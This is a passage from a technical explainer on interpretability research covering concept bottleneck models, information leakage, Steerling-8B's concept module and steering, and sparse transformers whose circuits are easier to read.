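| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |

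The bottleneck therefore did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, but it raised the error rate on the birds by a few percentage points or more. It also reduced reliance on backgrounds. When the researchers gave each species its own type of background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing, the standard network misclassified 62.7% of birds and the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50%.

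To simulate corrections, they replaced predicted concepts with the radiologists' labels. Replacing two lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when they replaced all ten, because f had learned from true labels. But in a joint model with λ set too low, inserting the true concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

These were small image networks, and the bird experiments assumed that experts never make mistakes. Later designs, some reviewed in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), also learn how concepts vary together, so correcting one can update others. In all of these models, overwriting a concept corrects only one case. It leaves g unchanged, so the model may make the same mistake on the next X-ray.

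### Information that a label doesn't cover

Correcting predicted concept values to their true values can make an answer worse if f has come to rely on other information in the predicted values. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's value carries information beyond what its label describes. In an example from Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a value labelled "sports" also contains information about gender.

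Leakage occurs easily because most bottleneck models pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose g gives clear bone spurs a probability of 0.9 on images from one hospital and 0.7 on images from another. Both values mean "yes", but f can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. If one hospital treats sicker patients, this information will improve the model's predictions, but the explanation will still include only bone spurs.

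Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how much can leak. They trained g to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using a set of digits that contained neither. They then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only g's two probabilities. The true concept labels were always "no", so with those labels f could only have guessed, and would have been right 50% of the time. With g's probabilities, it was right 69% of the time. The probability that an image is a four depends on how much it resembles one, which gives some indication of which digit it is.

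An incomplete list of concepts makes the problem worse. In another of their tests, the answer depended on three unrelated concepts, but the bottleneck included only two of them. A network that received the true values of those two reached an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two values must have carried information about the missing concept.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

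I_leak = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, c is the yes-or-no version of the concepts, and ĉ is the probabilities. If c leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss, and adding ĉ reduces it to 0.6 bits, the leakage is 0.4 bits. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead starts with the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether their predicted values are more useful than their true values. The paper also warns that a model can predict every concept accurately and still leak.

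### Remedies and side channels

None of the obvious remedies fully solves the problem. Rounding each probability to yes or no removes the finer differences, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could reveal a surprising amount about a digit. Training the concepts to be uncorrelated isn't enough either, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, a² has zero correlation with a, even though a determines it completely. The researchers also tried adding an unlabelled value to absorb the missing concept, but it did not reliably do so.

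Independent training prevents f from learning to use leaked information, because f is trained only on true labels. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, it was about four percentage points less accurate than joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to diagnose gaps in the concept list. If probabilities predict the answer much better than yes-or-no concepts do, the list probably lacks something important, and experts should revise it.

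Revising the list means labelling the data again, which is expensive. Some developers avoid this by using a language model to generate the concepts and CLIP, an image–text model, to label each image with the ones that fit. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that these labels are only as reliable as CLIP, whose output may not reflect what is in an individual image.

Other developers accept that the list will be incomplete and add a side channel, z, which carries unnamed information directly to the output:

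ŷ = f(ĉ, z)

This can restore lost accuracy, but it makes corrections less reliable. If z also contains information about the bone spur, that information remains after the named concept is set to zero. One remedy, which Gao and colleagues describe in a language model called CB-LLM, is to use adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), closing the channel altogether, so that the model is restricted to its bottleneck, can make its predictions substantially worse.

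### A concept library for a language model

A language model needs concepts for almost any subject, so nobody could write the list by hand. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues built a library automatically:

1. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks. A language model tagged each chunk with its topics, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. The language model named the rest, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. This left over 33,000 concepts.
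3. They trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to new text, and used it to label about 11 billion chunks of training data.

Volunteers looked at the words most characteristic of 100 concepts, to check whether the concepts made sense to people. In 55% of responses, they found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. In a later comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated how well labels fitted the words. The library's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by other volunteers averaged 3.50.

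The labels on the training data were less precise. Another language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present. The library also covers almost entirely subject matter, and 38% of it is science. It has about 80 labels for tone and only 8 relevant to alignment, which limits what it can reveal about a model's misbehaviour.

### How the concepts produce a word

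Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in hidden tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of always writing from left to right. A transformer processes the text and produces a residual stream h at each position. The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer, and rewrites h as a sum:

h = Σ_i k_i K_i + Σ_j u_j U_j + ε

K_i is a learned direction for named concept i, and k_i, between 0 and 1, is how strongly that concept is active. The second sum has the same form but covers about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. ε is whatever the concepts leave out. After the later stages of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token.

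The output layer multiplies h by a list of weights, W_y, to get the score for a possible token y. The score is therefore also a sum:

score(y) = Σ_i k_i K_i·W_y + Σ_j u_j U_j·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the token is "goal" and its score is 4.0. The concept "football" contributes 2.0, "stadiums" contributes 0.9 and "contract law" contributes −0.3. Removing "stadiums" from the sum lowers the score to exactly 3.1, but 1.4 of the original 4.0 (35%) has no named explanation.

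Several training objectives encourage the model to use the concepts as intended. The labels show that a chunk contains a concept but not which word expresses it, so training combines the concept's strengths k_t at different positions in the chunk:

k_chunk = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Two positions with strengths of 0.5 give 0.75. Training penalises the difference between this value and the label. Other loss terms train the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, and discourage linear correlation between the two groups. Removing linear correlation doesn't rule out every dependence, as the example of a and a² shows.

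To reduce leakage, Madsen and colleagues at first gave the output layer the true concept labels instead of the model's predictions. They gradually cut the proportion of true labels to half, and then to zero in a later stage called mid-training. The model won't have true labels when it is used, so it has to work without them, but removing them during training could also let it learn to pass extra information through its predicted concepts.

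### How much do the named concepts explain?

The remainder makes the sum exact by definition, as error terms do in attribution graphs, so it is more useful to ask how much of the score comes from the concepts.

Madsen and colleagues measure this as

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

where each term is that group's total contribution to the score. The share averaged 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after the model had learned to follow instructions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) similarly reports that over 84% of the contribution comes from the concept module.

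However, these figures include the unnamed concepts. In the "goal" example, the named concepts contribute 2.6 in total. If the other 1.4 consists of 1.2 from unnamed concepts and 0.2 from the remainder, named and unnamed concepts together supply 95% of the score, although named concepts supply only 65%. The 87.6% is therefore an upper limit on the named share, which could be much lower.

People can interpret the unnamed concepts afterwards, much as they interpret SAE features. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looked at the tokens that each concept promotes most, and found concepts for British spelling, typing errors and broken text encoding. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, unnamed concepts mostly scored 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for named ones.

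The remainder may matter less. Guide Labs reports that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks, and *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, also from Guide Labs, describes a version of the design without it. But Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder after comparing smaller models with and without it, because the models without it lost too much capability.

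### What the design costs

Madsen and colleagues trained matched models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They used both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models. In the left-to-right models, ten times as much computing power lowered the best achievable prediction error by about 13% without the module and about 15% with it. This doesn't necessarily mean that the module makes models learn faster, because it handicapped the smallest ones. It took up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose transformer had 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The results do suggest that any increase in prediction error from the module does not grow with scale.

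The larger models also identified concepts more accurately and drew more of their scores from the concept module. The trend in the smaller models predicted that Steerling-8B would draw 91.5% of its scores from the module, but it drew 87.6%.

The researchers compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the others ranged from 48.2% to 67.3% and averaged 57.8%. The claim that it comes within about 10% is based on these averages. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. The models also differed in their data and training methods, and the researchers did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module for comparison, so we can't tell how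 much of either gap the module caused.

### Correcting the model by steering

Named concepts should make steering easier, because nobody has to search for a direction after training. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model scored each text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on its quality, and the researchers took the harmonic mean of the two averages.

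| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompt naming the concept | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts did not become active however strongly the researchers steered. The model had never encountered such changes in training, so the researchers added four short phases in which they injected concepts at particular tokens and trained the model to respond. This helped, but steering still scored slightly below the earlier result for prompting. Prompting also outperformed every steering method in *AxBench*.

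Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that named concepts give more dependable control than directions found after training, because every output score is a linear function of the concepts' strengths. This holds for edits to the final sum, such as removing the contribution of "stadiums" from the score for "goal". But the steering in these tests added the concept's direction to earlier layers of the transformer. Later layers then processed the change, so its full effect could not be predicted from the sum.

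Even an edit to the final sum can have side effects. A concept raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others, so subtracting it has the opposite effect on both. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the scores for unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They fixed this by changing the score of each token v as follows:

new score = old score − s · ReLU(a_v)

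Here a_v is the concept's effect on the token and s is the strength of suppression. If the concept adds 2 to "publisher" and subtracts 1 from "breakpoints", suppression with s = 1 lowers "publisher" by 2 and leaves "breakpoints" unchanged.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes correcting harmful outputs by finding the concepts that contributed to them and suppressing those concepts while the model runs. The paper's example is a prompt that leads the model to give instructions for making explosive devices. In the independent medical triage study, however, editing relevant concepts corrected no more missed hazards than editing random ones.

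### Why did the wrong concept become active?

The transformer that produces h is no more transparent than another diffusion model's. Suppose Steerling-8B describes a cricket match in the language of football. The sum might show that the concept "football" raised the score for "goal", and a developer could suppress that concept. But the sum would not show whether the transformer had misread the word "pitch", ignored "wicket", or learned from mislabelled chunks of text.

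Some errors may not involve a wrong concept. Each concept has a fixed direction, so it favours the same tokens whenever it is active. A concept for multiplication can't by itself favour 408 as the answer to 12 × 34 and 391 as the answer to 17 × 23. The difference must come from the mixture of active concepts or from the remainder, and a list of the active concepts may look equally sensible whether the answer is right or wrong.

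Changing a concept's contribution changes the model's final scores, so the concepts do have a causal effect on them. But the transformer's earlier layers may determine the answer in ways that the labels don't describe, and the concept module may then divide the result into plausible topics. A commenter in an online discussion titled *Steerling-8B* worried that training a model to match concept labels could make it appear interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This worry is more reasonable for the earlier layers than for the final scores.

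The similar training text that Steerling-8B can retrieve doesn't explain why a concept became active either. The search uses a different model's representations, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's activations into that model's format.

An investigator still needs post-hoc methods such as activation patching to find the cause, but the concept module makes these easier to apply because it provides a specific target. In the cricket example, the investigator could patch earlier layers and see which changes reduce the strength of the "football" concept, instead of explaining the whole answer at once.

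## How do sparse models make circuits readable, and at what cost?

Steerling-8B's concept module does not make the transformer beneath it easier to read. Sparse models instead constrain the network's structure by limiting how many connections or neurons it can use. The main purpose of these limits is to reduce superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

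Language models seem to need superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) points out that large models contain information about little-known people, presumably more of them than the models have neurons.

A layer with two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only A is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B each appear at half their true strength.

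These errors do little harm if features are rare. If A and B are each active on 1% of inputs, independently, both are active on only 1 input in 10,000. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes toy networks that held more features as the features became rarer.

The arrangement is efficient but hard to read. The first neuron has an activation of 1 for feature A and −0.5 for B or C, so it has no single meaning, and any weight from it carries the influence of all three. A bigger network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to Elhage and colleagues, even arbitrarily large networks can keep many of their features in superposition.

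### An activation function that discouraged sharing

Anthropic tried to reduce superposition by changing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each activation by its softmax value, so strong activations suppress weak ones. The activations (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly change, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrink to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread over several neurons is weakened.

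On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. This loss in performance disappeared when layer normalisation was added after SoLU. Evaluators drawn from the paper's authors looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they quickly found a single concept that explained most of the strongest activations for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%.

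The normalisation probably allowed superposition to return, because its rescaling can restore a pattern that SoLU has shrunk. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that some features had moved into small activations, which the evaluators weren't examining. Anthropic has since become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

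### Keeping one weight in a thousand

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers restrict the connections between neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had only about 1 in 1,000 left. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many entries.

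The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch m, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream:

x̃_i = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) μ_i

If the switch m_i is 1, node i keeps its normal activation x_i. If m_i is 0, its activation is fixed at μ_i, its average over the training text. An optimiser searched for switch settings that kept task error low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. The circuit is the set of nodes left on, together with the nonzero weights between them.

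Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the circuit's task.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

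1. The first MLP layer writes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value as its key. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second value to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

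The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers think someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task. They chose three circuits to study closely because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### An error predicted from the circuit

Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing lists to predict errors. The model has to write "]" at the end of a flat list and "]]" at the end of a nested one. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes "]]" if the average is higher.

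The model averages over tokens instead of counting brackets, so the length of a list can change its answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model writes only one closing bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error, making the model write two closing brackets for a flat list.

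Both predicted errors occurred. A misleading comment made the model close a flat list twice, and long nested lists made the full model, not just the extracted circuit, write too few brackets. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar capability. The explanation let the researchers predict which inputs would fail and why, though ordinary testing might have found the same weakness. They do not report repairing the fault.

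### Do the circuits match the full model?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, but the circuits often misrepresented the model.

In one task, the model had to follow a man's name with "he" and a woman's with "she". Drori replaced the right answers with "is" and "when", which made the task nonsense. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, though it had about 30 nodes instead of 10. In another circuit, a node identified questions after pruning but not in the original model.

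A further test used prompts in which a pronoun had to match the gender of the first of two people. The prompts used to find the circuit always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Pruning often found a circuit that did well on these prompts but failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, so it must have been using a different method.

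Layer normalisation may be part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation then amplifies the small signal that is left. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits became much larger. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may be more faithful. Drori criticises the pruning method, not sparse training.

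In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a nonzero weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then checked whether the rule held on new text. For example, setting one weight to zero changed the predictions at the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

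| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The sparse models were much more readable, but most of their remaining weights still had no reliable rule. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so the method may have missed more complex roles. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

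### What weight sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. One reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that work on such blocks perform about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip.

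Setting more weights to zero also made predictions worse in models of the same total size, although it made circuits smaller. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both predictions and circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used sparse models with about 416 million parameters in total, but set at most 90% of the weights to zero.

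Leo Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, though they hope to build some as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

### Sparsifying a trained model

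It is cheaper to start from an existing model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added an on–off gate to every attention connection:

a′_ij = g_ij a_ij

Here a_ij is the usual attention weight, and the gate g_ij is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). Further training closed as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction error near its original level. In OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of connections stayed open, and the error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, only 0.22% stayed open, so most heads attended to nothing at most positions. Ordinary softmax does not allow this.

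With sparse attention, explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a letter-copying task took 9 attention heads instead of 61. Sparse attention also helps to explain the part of attention that attribution graphs leave out. For each connection in the graphs tested, the sparse model needed about one-sixteenth as many token pairs to account for 90% of the attention effects. However, the MLP layers stayed dense.

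Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, worked on the weights. They approximated a trained matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can remove it and measure the effect. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 version's error was 3.90, and fine-tuning reduced it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed more than 100 times as much text. About 68% of the weights were zero in both of these models, a much smaller share than in OpenAI's sparsest models.

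Both methods produce a model that is similar to the original but not identical. Even if the two models have similar average error, the converted one may not have the same particular failure, or the same mechanism behind it, so a developer would have to check.

### Experts the size of a neuron

The small networks, or experts, in a mixture-of-experts model are not automatically readable either. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites evidence that the active units in such models still respond to several unrelated things.

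Their own design resembles a mixture in which every expert is a single neuron. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can pass on their output for a given token. They trained the model on simple children's stories. Another language model wrote descriptions of the sparse model's neurons, which predicted when a neuron was active with 86.6% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). In a dense model with the same prediction error, accuracy was 60.5%. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced the model's prediction almost fully, and the median was 12.

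The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense one to predict equally well. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the error roughly followed

L = 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and K is the number of neurons active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same error. When the researchers trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, much as the theory of superposition would predict.

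### Can a sparse model stand in for a dense one?

A developer whose dense model has failed can't simply study a sparse model instead, because the sparse model may not make the same mistake, or may make it for a different reason. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models had trouble predicting largely the same tokens and that both failed on long lists. But a dense model could lose track of brackets in a long list without averaging them as the sparse model does.

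To link sparse and dense models more directly, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translated activations between the two before each attention and MLP layer. They also ran hybrids that used the earlier layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and trained the sparse model to make the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's.

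They then changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These results show that researchers can use a readable part of the sparse model to steer the dense one, but the dense model may not normally use the same mechanism. The translated change could act through a dormant pathway, as in the patching illusions described earlier. To diagnose a failure this way, a developer would first have to confirm that the sparse model fails on the same inputs, then test whether the mechanism found there also causes the failure in the dense model. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models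 only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception.

Tracing a circuit may not always require a stand-in. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. A circuit with few neurons is easier to study, though each neuron may still have several meanings.

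Researchers can also use sparse models to measure the error of their diagnostic tools, because the correct parts are known, unlike in an ordinary dense model. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer of their model, giving each the right number of features. They then compared each neuron's true output direction with the closest one that each tool had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.
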